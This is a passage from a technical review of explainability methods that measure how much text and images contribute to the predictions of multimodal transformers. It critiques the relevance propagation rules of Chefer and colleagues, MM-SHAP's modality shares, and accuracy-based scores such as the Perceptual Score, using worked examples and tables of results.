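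This rule also makes the scores depend on the scale of the logits. Every entry of Ā contains a gradient of the final output, so a route through two layers multiplies two such gradients. Multiplying all logits by ten doesn't change the model's top answer. But direct contributions grow tenfold, while the two-layer contribution grows a hundredfold. The car's score becomes 20 + 15 × 4 = 80, compared with 15 for the word and 10 for the luggage, and the text's share falls from 29% to 14%. Integrated gradients and Shapley values would multiply every score by ten and leave the shares unchanged.

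VisualBERT, which puts words and image regions into one sequence, needs only this rule. LXMERT processes them in separate streams, so it needs four tables: text to text, image to image, and one in each direction between them. The two between modalities start at zero. When words (t) attend to image objects (i), the updates are

$$R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+(\bar R^{tt})^{\mathsf T}\bar A\,\bar R^{ii},\qquad R^{tt}\leftarrow R^{tt}+\bar A\,R^{it}$$

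The second update accounts for information that passed from the text to the image and is now returning to the text. For each later self-attention layer in the text stream, the method also multiplies R^ti by Ā and adds the product to R^ti, because self-attention spreads image information already present in some words to others.

The bar over R means that R has been normalised. Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity, scale each row to sum to one, and add the identity back. They do this because multiplying by gradients tends to produce small values, and they want a token's own content and its absorbed context to count equally. But normalisation can greatly inflate small contributions. If the car object had absorbed 0.02 from the luggage and nothing else, the 0.02 would become 1. An answer token with a relevance score of 2 for the car would then also get 2 for the luggage, instead of 0.04.

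The final text scores come from the answer token's row of R^tt, and the image scores from its row of R^ti. The update for R^ti uses normalised tables and the one for R^tt does not, so the two sets of scores have no common unit. A modality share computed from them would be hard to defend, and Chefer and colleagues don't report one.

### Perturbation tests on LXMERT

On LXMERT, they instead tested each modality separately. They took 10,000 random questions from the validation set of VQA, a dataset of questions about images, and gradually removed either image or text tokens. Accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-scored tokens are removed first, and hold up when the lowest-scored are removed first. They report the area under the accuracy curve.

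| Method | Image, highest first (lower is better) | Image, lowest first (higher is better) | Text, highest first (lower is better) | Text, lowest first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 | 51.10 | 63.24 | 21.61 | 48.70 |
| Their 2020 method | 52.75 | 61.46 | 21.68 | 48.24 |
| Partial relevance propagation | 52.82 | 60.90 | 24.22 | 45.15 |
| Attention in the last layer | 54.17 | 61.34 | 32.56 | 38.32 |
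| Rollout (attention combined across layers) | 57.23 | 58.64 | 39.29 | 32.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 59.21 | 60.08 | 34.14 | 37.99 |

The new method came first in all four tests. It beat the same group's 2020 method by under two points on images and by under half a point on text, where the two use nearly the same rule. On VisualBERT, the older method was slightly better when the highest-scored image tokens were removed first (49.39 against 49.90, where lower is better). The clearest result is that both methods rank words far better than rollout or Grad-CAM.

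Accuracy stayed above zero even when every token of one modality was removed, because the model could still make some correct predictions from the other. Like the earlier tests on text classifiers, these tests rank tokens within one modality, so they provide no evidence about modality shares.

### Later comparisons

The method did less well in *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022), which was co-written by Lior Wolf, one of the method's inventors. Ali and colleagues added tokens or graph nodes to an empty input, from highest to lowest score, and measured the average probability of the correct class. The method did worse than gradient times input on six of nine datasets, and worse than the paper's own relevance propagation method on all nine. The gap was largest for handwritten digits represented as graphs of image segments, where the method scored 0.426, gradient times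 input 0.942 and random ordering 0.324. Ali and colleagues found that attention-based methods gave too much relevance to the background. None of the nine datasets combined images with text.

Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures*, question the normalisation step. Their method omits it and keeps the information from the two sources separate throughout. They repeated a test in which Chefer and colleagues turned relevance maps for DETR, an object detector, into object outlines. An automatic threshold separates the object from the background, and the score is the average precision of the outlines.

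| Method | Automatic threshold | 0.3 × automatic threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| Cui and colleagues, negatives removed | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| Cui and colleagues, absolute values | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| Cui and colleagues, negatives removed, normalisation added back | 13.2 | 7.3 |

The ranking depends on the threshold, and adding the normalisation back reproduces the older method's results almost exactly. Cui and colleagues conclude that the normalisation adds noise, which happens to improve scores under the automatic threshold. However, they chose the lower threshold because its outlines looked most like the original maps, so results at that threshold aren't an independent test. On LXMERT, the two methods' maps looked similar, and they concede that the perturbation tests don't fully support their claim of greater accuracy. They also cite the 2021 image test as a case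 where the scores contradict how the maps look, but they misread it, because a lower area was better in that test.

Their method can also keep negative products. When they explained the logit of "yes" or "no" alone, the signed maps were hard to interpret. When they explained the difference between the two logits for the question "is there a zebra?", the map showed the zebra as evidence for "yes" and an elephant as evidence for "no". This seems promising for recovering opposing evidence, though they show only a few images. Signs become unreliable over several layers, because two negative entries along a route multiply to a positive one.

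### Conservation in layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation works in the opposite direction, from the output back to the input, and each layer must hand on the full amount it receives. For a linear layer with inputs xᵢ, weights wᵢⱼ and outputs yⱼ, the basic rule is

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k}x_k w_{kj}}\,R(y_j)$$

If three inputs contribute 3, 4 and −3 to a neuron with a relevance of 4, they receive relevances of 3, 4 and −3. The negative contribution stays negative, and the total is still 4. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that some relevance is lost in practice, because bias terms and the small constants that prevent division by zero absorb part of it.

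Attention breaks this conservation because it multiplies vectors by weights that also depend on the input. If a relevance of 4 arrives at such a product, the ordinary rule sends 4 to the weights and another 4 to the vectors, so the total doubles. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer et al., 2020) introduced a method that rescales the two amounts so that they add up to 4 again.

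Normalisation layers have the opposite effect. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant ε under the square root. Ali and colleagues show that under gradient times input, relevance shrinks as it passes back through this layer:

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, the normalization layer preserves only about 0.001% of the relevance. Doubling all the inputs barely changes the layer's output, so the inputs as a whole get almost no relevance, even though all the information the model uses passes through the layer.

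Ali and colleagues correct both layers by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants when computing the explanation. This makes the layers linear, so gradient times input on the partly frozen model conserves relevance except for biases. In their experiments on film reviews and digits, the summed relevance tracked the model's output closely. With ordinary gradient times input on digits, the sum tended to fall as the output rose. *RelP* (2025), which uses relevance to find the components responsible for a language model's behaviour, lists the same rule for attention.

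Freezing the attention weights can distort comparisons between text and images, because a word that affects the answer by directing attention to the right patch gets no credit for doing so. In the earlier example, suppose the joint term 2·t·v₁ arises because "vehicle" acts as the attention weight on the car patch. Both units then go to the patch, so the scores change from 3, 4 and −3 to 2, 5 and −3, and the text's share of signed sums falls from 75% to 50%. AttnLRP, which did well in the tests by Arras and colleagues, also propagates relevance through the calculation of the attention weights, so the word can receive part of the credit.

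### Conservation and completeness

Conservation and completeness can give different totals, although Ali and colleagues treat them as two names for one axiom. Relevance propagation distributes the output itself, apart from what the biases absorb, while integrated gradients distributes the output's difference from a baseline. In the worked example, the car was already present in the baseline t = 0, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, so integrated gradients had only 1 unit to distribute. Relevance propagation still distributes 4. It therefore can't measure how much a photograph adds compared with a grey image or a different photograph.

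In a chat model, integrated gradients at the embedding layer gives template tokens a score of zero because they cancel against the baseline. Relevance propagation has no baseline, so it can give them a large score and change the text total. Anyone reporting a text share should therefore state whether it includes template tokens.

Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, used AttnLRP to compute such shares from summed relevance. On 100 questions about objects present in the picture, the image's share in LLaVA-1.5 was 10%. They define the share with plain sums, which would make it signed, but they also normalise the token scores to between 0 and 1. If they did this by shifting the scores so that the lowest became 0, negative scores became small or zero, tokens with no relevance may have gained some, and the shares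 no longer divide up the logit.

They then adjusted the model's internal attention vectors while it generated each answer, to shift relevance towards the image. The image's share rose to 17%, as expected, since the procedure optimises for image relevance. The proportion of image relevance inside the queried object's bounding box also rose, from 27% to 35%, which is more informative because the procedure had no access to the box. Average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. So the scores identify something in the model that affects its answers, but this doesn't establish that 10% was the right measure of the image's contribution.

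### Ranking text and images together

Several recent methods return to attention for models that generate text. *Task-Related Token Compression in Multimodal Large Language Models from an Explainability Perspective* (2025) uses maps similar to those of Chefer and colleagues to discard image tokens. Keeping the top-ranked half of these tokens preserved over 98% of performance on image benchmarks. Many patches are redundant, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking is accurate, and it does not test relevance scores for the text.

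*GLIMPSE* scores both the prompt and the image, and weights each generated word differently for the two maps. A word counts more towards the image map if it relates closely to the prompt, and more towards the prompt map if it relates closely to the image. This favours words that connect the two modalities, such as "SUV" in an answer about the car. But because the prompt and image totals use different word weights, their ratio is not a modality share in the usual sense.

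*MultAttnAttrib* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) ranks passages and pictures in long documents as sources for an answer. It uses raw attention weights, without gradients, from a few heads of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. It selects these heads by replacing the correct evidence with material from another document and measuring how much each head's attention to that position drops. Because this test measures attention and not the output, the selected heads respond to the evidence but may not affect the answer.

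They put text and images on one scale in three steps:

1. An image's score is the average attention to its patches, and a passage's score is the average over a sliding window of text tokens.
2. They rescale all the scores in a document together, so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. They cite every image and passage above a threshold, with separate thresholds for images and text, tuned on 90 examples with known sources.

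The joint rescaling applies the same formula to every score, so it can't correct an imbalance between the modalities. Only the separate thresholds can, and only on average. If the relevant part of a chart covers 20 of its 400 patches and the heads give the rest no attention, the average over the whole chart is a twentieth of the average over those 20 patches.

The choice of heads also matters. Only one head ranked among the four best for both text and images, and 11 ranked in the top 20 for both. Selecting more text heads than image heads would tilt the average towards text.

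On 608 test questions, the method found the marked sources better than prompting the same model to cite them, by over 20% according to Tran and colleagues, and was about seven times faster. The benchmark tests whether a passage or picture supports the answer, not whether the model relied on it. Attention weights are never negative, so the method can't single out a picture that contradicts the answer. *Tracing the Evidence* ranks image and question tokens together by the absolute value of their scores, so strong evidence against the answer appears near the top alongside strong evidence for it.

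## Text and image shares from Shapley values in LXMERT, CLIP and ALBEF

MM-SHAP measures how much text and image each contribute to a prediction, as percentages such as 60% text and 40% image. Parcalabescu and Frank introduced it in 2022 and applied it to LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF. ALBEF encodes image and text separately, as CLIP does, and then joins them with cross-attention layers. Unlike the attention-based maps, MM-SHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works for all three designs. LXMERT, CLIP and ALBEF date from 2019 to 2021, and most current vision-language models generate text instead, but researchers still use the formula and have adapted it to other inputs, including music in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025).

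### From masked inputs to a text share

The players in the Shapley calculation are the text tokens and the patches of a grid laid over the image. The grid usually has 16 patches, regardless of how the model itself divides the image. LXMERT still detects 36 objects, and CLIP still uses its own 32-pixel patches. Parcalabescu and Frank black out pixels rather than masking features because LXMERT's image features mix information from neighbouring areas, so the features of other regions could still contain information about a masked one. The special tokens that begin and separate texts always get a score of zero because they are meant to gather information from both modalities.

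With p players there are 2ᵖ subsets, and Parcalabescu and Frank sample 2p + 1 of them. An image with a typical caption has about 40 players, so they sample 81 of roughly a trillion subsets. On one graphics card, each image-caption pair takes 2 seconds for ALBEF, 3 for CLIP and 15 for LXMERT.

They don't name their sampling algorithm, but 2p + 1 runs are about what SHAP's *Permutation explainer* needs for one round. That algorithm reveals the players one at a time in some order, then in reverse, and averages each player's two contributions. In the worked example with the car and the luggage, this averages the text-first and image-first scores from earlier, which gives the exact Shapley values of 3, 4 and −3. According to SHAP's documentation, one round is exact if players interact only in pairs. With larger interactions, the scores still add up to the right total, but individual scores can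 be wrong. For example, if an output of 1 requires three players together, one round gives ½ to the first and last players and nothing to the middle one, although each should get ⅓.

MM-SHAP then removes the signs and adds up each modality:

$$\Phi_T=\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|,\qquad \Phi_I=\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|,\qquad \text{text share}=\frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I}$$

A token therefore counts as active whether it raises or lowers the prediction, and one of Parcalabescu and Frank's examples shows the drawback. A photograph shows a phone, and an altered caption mentions a keyboard instead. The word "keyboard" lowers ALBEF's score for how well the caption matches the image, as it should, but raises the scores of CLIP and LXMERT. The text share does not distinguish between a word that exposes the error and one that hides it.

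### The objections to accuracy

Earlier studies measured the importance of an image by how much accuracy fell without it:

$$\text{importance of the image}=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{image, text})-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{text only})$$

Parcalabescu and Frank object that this misses wrong answers that still depended on the image. Suppose LXMERT bases its answer on the car in the car-park photograph but says "van". The answer is wrong with the photograph and probably without it, so the difference is zero.

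The measure also fails in image-sentence alignment, where the model must decide whether a caption describes an image. If the photograph shows a cat and the caption describes a dog, the correct answer is "no match", and it stays correct when a researcher deletes the photograph or swaps in a random one. A model that carefully compared the photograph with the caption would therefore get an image importance of zero.

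MM-SHAP solves the first problem because it explains the model's output whether or not that output is correct. It only partly solves the second. The table gives invented match probabilities for a matching and a mismatched pair.

| Visible input | Matching pair | Mismatched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Caption only | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Image only | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.01 |

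If the caption and the image are the two players, each gets 0.45 for the matching pair and −0.02 for the mismatched one. The text share is 50% in both cases, although the output changed more than 20 times as much for the matching pair. With single tokens as players, a caption with only one wrong word can produce larger scores that cancel, so the share is then a fraction of a larger absolute total. Reporting that total next to the share would let readers tell these cases apart.

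An ALBEF model fine-tuned to answer questions about images predicted "no match" for every image-caption pair in the VALSE benchmark, whether or not the caption was correct. Parcalabescu and Frank consider it an advantage that they could still compute the model's text share, 62.4%. But the model ranked correct captions above wrong ones only 50.7% of the time, about chance level, so the 62.4% may describe small fluctuations in probability unrelated to whether the caption fits.

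### Results for the six models

VALSE pairs each photograph with a correct caption and a "foil", a copy of the caption with one phrase changed so that it no longer fits the photograph. The changes test six aspects of language, including counting, spatial relations and actions. Parcalabescu and Frank added a set with changed nouns. The table shows the average text share for correct captions, its range over the 11 test sets, and how often the model scored the correct caption above its foil.

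| Model | Text share | Range | Caption scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7% | 44.7–52.6% | 64.0% |
| LXMERT | 41.9% | 36.1–51.7% | 59.6% |
| ALBEF, image retrieval (MSCOCO) | 60.9% | 56.7–64.1% | 73.6% |
| ALBEF, image retrieval (Flickr30k) | 60.6% | 58.9–63.5% | 72.1% |
| ALBEF, locating described objects | 56.0% | 53.3–58.9% | 66.0% |
| ALBEF, questions about images | 62.4% | 59.3–64.6% | 50.7% |

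LXMERT leans towards the image, ALBEF towards the text, and CLIP towards neither. This result was new at the time because earlier studies had each found that all their models leaned the same way. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute CLIP's even split to its two encoders, which exchange no information until the final dot product. The dot product also makes the two shares more equal. The four ALBEF models differ by up to 6 points, so fine-tuning has some effect on the share.

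These averages are a poor guide to single predictions, because the text share varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 12 points. CLIP's average is 8.8 points above LXMERT's, but if the shares are normally distributed and independent, a random CLIP prediction would still have a lower text share than a random LXMERT prediction about 30% of the time. The averages are precise, since a standard deviation of 12 points over the 1,500 samples Parcalabescu and Frank took from the photograph collection MSCOCO gives a standard error of only 0.3 points.

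Comparisons between models also mix two kinds of output. LXMERT and ALBEF produce a match probability, which can't rise above 1, while CLIP produces a similarity score that is not a probability. For one photograph, LXMERT gave the correct caption a match probability of 99.5% and the foil 99.4%. When the probability is this close to 1, removing a single word from the full input barely changes it, even if the underlying logit changes a lot.

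Parcalabescu and Frank take the stability of the text share as evidence that it measures something other than performance. When they switched from counting tasks with small numbers to a harder version designed to catch models that favour small numbers, LXMERT's score in the last column fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, but its text share only moved from 47.3% to 46.4%. Across individual samples, the correlation between accuracy and text share was around 0.02 in most cases and never much above 0.1. These results show that the text share isn't just another measure of accuracy. However, a share determined largely by the number of words and patches would be just as stable and uncorrelated with accuracy, so the stability doesn't show that the share measures reliance on a modality.

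The share is much less stable when the task changes. On MSCOCO photographs, LXMERT's text share was 35.5% with matching captions and 62.8% with random ones. For one of the ALBEF models, the share fell from 63.4% to 54.3% with the same change in captions. Calling LXMERT a "visual" model without naming the task and the kind of caption is therefore risky.

### Three measurements of LXMERT on visual questions

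For questions about images, MM-SHAP can be compared with accuracy-based measures. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) defined the best known of these, the Perceptual Score, as the loss of accuracy when one modality comes from another sample chosen at random. To measure the image's score, they kept each question and paired it with five images from other questions. They swapped inputs rather than deleting them because swapping has no settings to tune.

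On the VQAv2 dataset, LXMERT's accuracy was 69.0% with the right inputs, 36.5% with swapped images and 27.4% with swapped questions, so the scores are 32.5 points for the image and 41.6 for the question. Parcalabescu and Frank also report that accuracy fell from 72.5% with both inputs to 31% when the image was deleted and 8% when the text was deleted, losses of about 41.5 and 64.5 points.

| Measure | Image | Text | Text as a share of the two |
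|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | 48.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Perceptual Score | 32.5 points | 41.6 points | 56% |
| Deletion | 41.5 points | 64.5 points | 61% |

Parcalabescu and Frank describe LXMERT as balanced on this task and contrast this with the Perceptual Score, which is higher for text. The disagreement looks smaller in the last column, where all three measures are on the same side of 50%. That column is only a rough guide, though, because a question that needs both inputs counts towards both Perceptual Scores. The two scores therefore add up to 74 points, more than the 69 points of accuracy there were to lose.

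The remaining differences have several causes. Deleting the question hurts accuracy most because nothing then indicates whether to answer with a number, a colour or "yes". Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that deletion reveals more about the task than about the model, and any model would probably do badly with a photograph and no question. Swapping the question for another does less damage. LXMERT still answered 64% of yes/no questions correctly after the swap, probably because most of the replacements were also yes/no questions and so still indicated what type of answer to give.

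Yes/no questions also hide the image's influence, because a guess is right about half the time. The table shows how much the Perceptual Score depends on the type of question.

| Question type | Accuracy | Image score | Question score | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 85.3% | 20.7 | 21.5 | 49.5% |
| Number | 52.7% | 38.2 | 39.7 | 19.0% |
| Other | 60.9% | 44.1 | 57.4 | 3.5% |

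The two scores are almost equal for the first two types, so nearly all of the overall preference for text comes from the "other" questions. Gat and colleagues also divide the scores by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, to adjust for how easy the task is. In a second version, they divide by the model's own accuracy, so that better models don't automatically get higher scores. Neither version changes the ratio of the image score to the text score for a given model and dataset.

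A swap may also leave the relevant content in place. If the replacement photograph also shows an SUV, the answer "SUV" stays correct even for a model that relies entirely on the picture. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that swaps within a class and swaps between classes change the score in opposite directions, so their effects can cancel, and it proposes reporting them separately.

Unlike both accuracy measures, MM-SHAP tracks changes in the model's output, whether or not the answer is correct, and averages over many partly masked inputs. A model may still identify the type of answer required when half the question is hidden. The drop after complete deletion is only one of many comparisons that go into the share.

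Parcalabescu and Frank reject Gat and colleagues' finding that LXMERT relies more on text than on images. They cite LXMERT's 41.9% text share on VALSE and side with a 2021 ablation study by Stella Frank, Emanuele Bugliarello and Desmond Elliott, which found that images mattered more. But Gat and colleagues tested question answering, where MM-SHAP also gives text shares above half, 51.5% on VQA and 57.8% on GQA. LXMERT may well rely more on images when it judges captions and more on text when it answers questions.

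Accuracy-based measures are still useful for finding shortcuts. Gat and colleagues tested CSS, then the most accurate model on a version of the question dataset in which answer frequencies differ between training and test data. On yes/no questions, swapping the images lowered its accuracy only from 83.1% to 82.5%. They suspected that the altered training examples CSS generates had simply changed how often each answer appeared, so they trained an older model, LMH, on the same mix of answers without altering any images or questions. Its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, close to the 57.9% of CSS. They wanted to know whether the model needed the image to answer correctly, which a text share does not measure.

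### Efficiency and additivity without signs

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that Shapley values suit a modality score because of efficiency, which lets them divide a prediction among tokens, and additivity (the values for a sum of games are the sums of the values for each game), which they rely on to average over samples. Both properties hold only for signed values. Efficiency fails for absolute values because, as the worked example showed, they don't add up to the change in the output. Absolute values do keep two other properties, giving equal scores to players with identical effects and zero to a player with no effect.

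To see how additivity fails, suppose two models each receive one word and one patch. The word has a value of 2 in both models, while the patch has a value of 2 in the first and −2 in the second. The text share is 50% in each model. A model that averages their outputs has values of 2 for the word and 0 for the patch, so its text share is 100%.

Even if the Shapley values kept their signs, additivity would not fully justify averaging them over samples, because the players change from one sample to the next. For example, the third word of one caption does not correspond to the third word of another. Only the text and image totals have the same meaning in every sample.

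Researchers can still average the shares over a dataset, as long as they treat the result as a descriptive statistic. The average gives every sample the same weight, however little the inputs affected the output. Suppose the absolute totals are 9 for text and 1 for the image in one sample, and 0.1 and 0.9 in another. The average text share is 50%, but adding up the totals before dividing gives 83%. The first figure is appropriate for describing the typical sample, and the second for describing the total effect.

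Dropping the signs also changes the effect of sampling error. Parcalabescu and Frank used ten times as many subsets for their illustrations of single samples, but consider this unnecessary for dataset averages because the fluctuations average out. This holds for signed values but not for absolute ones, as with the noisy patch scores earlier. If the errors add a similar amount to each token's absolute score and there are as many words as patches, they pull the text share towards 50%. For example, if the true totals were 6 for text and 2 for the image, sampling error that added 2 to each would lower the text share from 75% to 67%. Recomputing the averages on VALSE with ten times as many subsets would measure this effect directly.

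Treating each modality as a single player and keeping the sign of its value preserves both efficiency and additivity. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) does this for visual, audio and text input, dividing the model's accuracy among them. It corrupts a modality instead of removing it, and with three players only eight combinations need testing. Negative values are still a problem for percentage shares, and the benchmark gives no percentages for the seven of its ten models that have one. Using accuracy also brings back the problem of wrong answers, but the same calculation would work with logits.

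### Matching the number of patches to the text

Parcalabescu and Frank match the grid to the text by dividing the image into more, smaller patches for longer texts and fewer, larger patches for shorter ones, so that the method can handle captions and images of any size. In their later study of generative models, they say that this ensures a "fair payout" to both modalities.

The adjustment largely determines what a share of 50% means. If a match score rises only when every word and every patch is visible, as in the earlier example with one word and 16 patches, the text share is simply the proportion of players that are words:

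| Words | Patches | Text share |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 94% |
| 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 16 | 49 | 25% |

The model is the same in each row. With equal numbers of words and patches, a share of 50% means that the average word and the average patch have the same absolute score. This convention is reasonable, but nothing in the model makes one word equivalent to a sixteenth of a photograph.

It is also unclear how closely the number of text tokens matches the number of patches. Parcalabescu and Frank mention around 40 players for captions of ordinary length. If 16 of them are patches, 24 are text tokens, and equal scores for all players would give a text share of 60%. This is only a rough check, because the figures of 40 and 16 may come from different sets of samples. But if the neutral point were 60%, ALBEF's text shares of 56% to 62% would look much less one-sided, and LXMERT's 41.9% would look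 more one-sided. Publishing the average numbers of words and patches for each test set would settle this.

Differences in text share between models on the same captions are easier to defend than a single share's distance from 50%, because each model gets the same grid. Comparisons across the two studies are harder. The generative models needed longer prompts, so their images usually had 36 patches instead of 16, and a change in text share could come from the models, the prompts or the smaller patches. Running one set of captions with grids of 9, 16, 25 and 36 patches would show how much of the change the grid size can explain.

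Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, report two figures instead of matching the counts. They use the same absolute share for the frames of a video, the words of a question and the words of the answer options. Because a modality with many elements can dominate that share, they also average the absolute scores within each modality before comparing them. For the model FrozenBiLM, which saw 10 frames per video, the results on one dataset were:

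| Measure | Video | Question | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the totals | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| Share of the averages per element | 31% | 46% | 23% |

The answer options come first in one row and last in the other. The two rows would be identical if all three had the same number of elements, so matching the number of patches to the number of words amounts to choosing the second row in advance.

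## Modality shares for generated answers, audio and video

To get one text share for a whole answer, such as "black SUV" for the car-park photograph, a researcher has to combine each input token's scores across the generated words. The result depends on whether the researcher takes absolute values before or after combining them. The shares below are calculated from absolute mass unless stated otherwise.

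### Signs before or after combining words

Parcalabescu and Frank extended MM-SHAP to models that generate text in three steps. If φ_j^t is the Shapley value of input token j for generated word t, and the answer has T words, they compute

$$r_j^t=\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i|\phi_i^t|},\qquad \phi_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_j^t,\qquad \text{text share}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j}|\phi_j|}$$

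The rescaling makes the absolute scores for each word add up to 1, and the signs disappear only in the last formula.

*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* takes the absolute value of each score, then sums these values over all words and all input tokens of a modality, without rescaling. The invented example below has one question token and one patch.

| | "black" | "SUV" | Average, then remove signs | Remove signs, then sum |
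|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question token | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Patch | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Text share | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Averaging the scores before removing their signs shows whether an input pushes the answer as a whole in one direction, while removing the signs first shows how strongly the input affects individual words, in either direction.

If signed Shapley values are computed on log-probabilities, a token's values for each word of an answer add up to its value for the whole answer. This is because the answer's log-probability is the sum of its words' log-probabilities, each given the words before it, and Shapley values are additive. *Tracing the Evidence* scores the whole answer directly. It measures how far the log-probability of the output falls without the text, without the image and without both, then computes a signed image share from the two-player Shapley values.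 Parcalabescu and Frank explain probabilities and rescale them word by word, so their averages don't correspond to a change in any single output.

The scores are rescaled for each word because their size varies with the word's probability. Rescaling gives every word equal weight, including words that the input hardly affects. Suppose a model answers "It is clearly an SUV". For each of the first four words, the text scores 0.009 and the image 0.001, perhaps because each word follows almost automatically from the ones before it. For "SUV", the text scores 0.2 and the image 0.6. With rescaling, the text share is the average of four shares of 90% and one of 25%, which is 77%. Without rescaling, it is 28%. No scores cancel here, so the whole difference comes from rescaling.

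If a word's scores are tiny and mostly sampling error, rescaling them magnifies the error. Without rescaling, though, one word with very large scores can determine the modality share for a long explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank consider rescaling necessary but treat how to combine the words' scores as an open choice. They average because they expect all words to be equally important, and they don't claim that averaging is better than the alternatives. One alternative is to rescale each word's scores, take their absolute values and then average, which would keep the equal weights but prevent positive and negative scores from cancelling.

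### Units, token counts and prompts

Pollard and Wray apply Shapley values to questions about videos, and *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) applies them to speech recognition from sound and lip movements. These two studies and the two before them score different units and count different parts of the text.

| Study | Units | Unequal counts | Prompt | Generated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
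| Parcalabescu and Frank | Text tokens and image patches | More patches for longer texts, usually 36 | Counts as text | Rescale, average, remove signs |
| *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* | Text tokens and windows of sound | As many windows as text tokens | System instructions and special markers don't count | Remove signs, sum |
| Pollard and Wray | Video frames, and words, numbers and punctuation marks | Both totals and averages per unit | Only the question and answer options count | One answer letter |
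| Cappellazzo and colleagues | Audio and video features | Same number of units per second | Doesn't count | Remove signs, sum |

The meaning of a text share depends on how a study treats the prompt. If the study masks the instructions, it credits the text with any rise they cause in all the possible answers, as in the "nature" example. If the instructions stay visible in every masked version, the scores exclude their separate effect. Cappellazzo and colleagues also keep the words generated so far visible when they explain the next one, so their shares divide only what sound and video add to those words.

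### Four vision-language models from 2023 and 2024

Parcalabescu and Frank tested four models with 7 billion parameters each on 100 random samples per dataset. The table gives text shares for VQA, where the models answer freely, and for VALSE, where they choose between a correct caption and a foil. The models either explained an answer they had already given or reasoned step by step before answering.

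| Model | VQA: answer | VQA: explanation afterwards | VQA: reasoning beforehand | VALSE: answer | VALSE: explanation afterwards | VALSE: reasoning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% | 88% | 71% | 64% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% | 96% | 85% | 75% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% | 91% | 87% | 84% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% | 87% | 85% | 84% |

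In every task, text had a share of at least 84% for answers and at least 60% for explanations. The results were similar on GQA, another dataset of questions about images, and on a balanced version of it with weaker language biases. According to the paper's discussion, text shares rose on the balanced version, but in its results table they are unchanged or up to 4 points lower.

Image shares were higher for explanations than for answers. For example, when Parcalabescu and Frank asked where the horse was in a street scene, the image's share in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral was 3% for the answer and 40% for the explanation that followed. They report that the increase is larger when the model reasons before answering, which is true on VALSE, but the opposite is true for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral on VQA and both versions of GQA.

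Part of the increase could come from averaging over more words. Suppose two question tokens have 90% of the absolute mass and a patch has 10% for every word. The text share is then 90% in a one-word answer. The table shows a two-word explanation in which the question tokens' signs vary.

| | First word | Second word | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question token | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.15 |
| Second question token | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.15 |
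| Patch | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Text share | 90% | 90% | 75% |

The image's share rises from 10% to 25%, although it is 10% for each word. If the image scores cancelled instead, the image's share would fall, so the direction of any bias in the published figures is unknown. Parcalabescu and Frank match the number of patches to the length of the text input, so they argue that longer outputs don't explain the increase. But matching the inputs doesn't prevent scores from cancelling between output words. Taking absolute values before averaging would test whether cancellation explains the increase, and it would need no new model runs if the researchers kept the scores for each word.

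CC-SHAP, another measure in the same study, tests whether a model uses its input in the same way for an answer and its explanation. It is the cosine similarity between the two lists of averaged scores, so 1 means the same proportions and −1 means the same proportions with all signs reversed. The signed average suits this measure because a token that supports the answer and opposes the explanation should lower the similarity. On VQA, with the explanation given after the answer, CC-SHAP was 0.43 for mPLUG-Owl3 and −0.07 for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral.

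All four models appeared between October 2023 and August 2024, so these results can't be assumed to hold for current systems. Parcalabescu and Frank left open whether text dominates because of training and architecture or because of language cues in the test questions. Later studies of audio and video found much more variation between models and tasks.

### Questions about music

*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* tests two models on multiple-choice questions from the MuChoMusic benchmark. The researchers silenced short windows of the recording and replaced text tokens with a mask token, then measured the logits of the words in the model's original answer. For a 10-second clip with 100 text tokens, each window lasts about 100 milliseconds. They ran the test with and without a worked example in the prompt.

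| Model | Accuracy, with example | Audio share, with example | Accuracy, no example | Audio share, no example |
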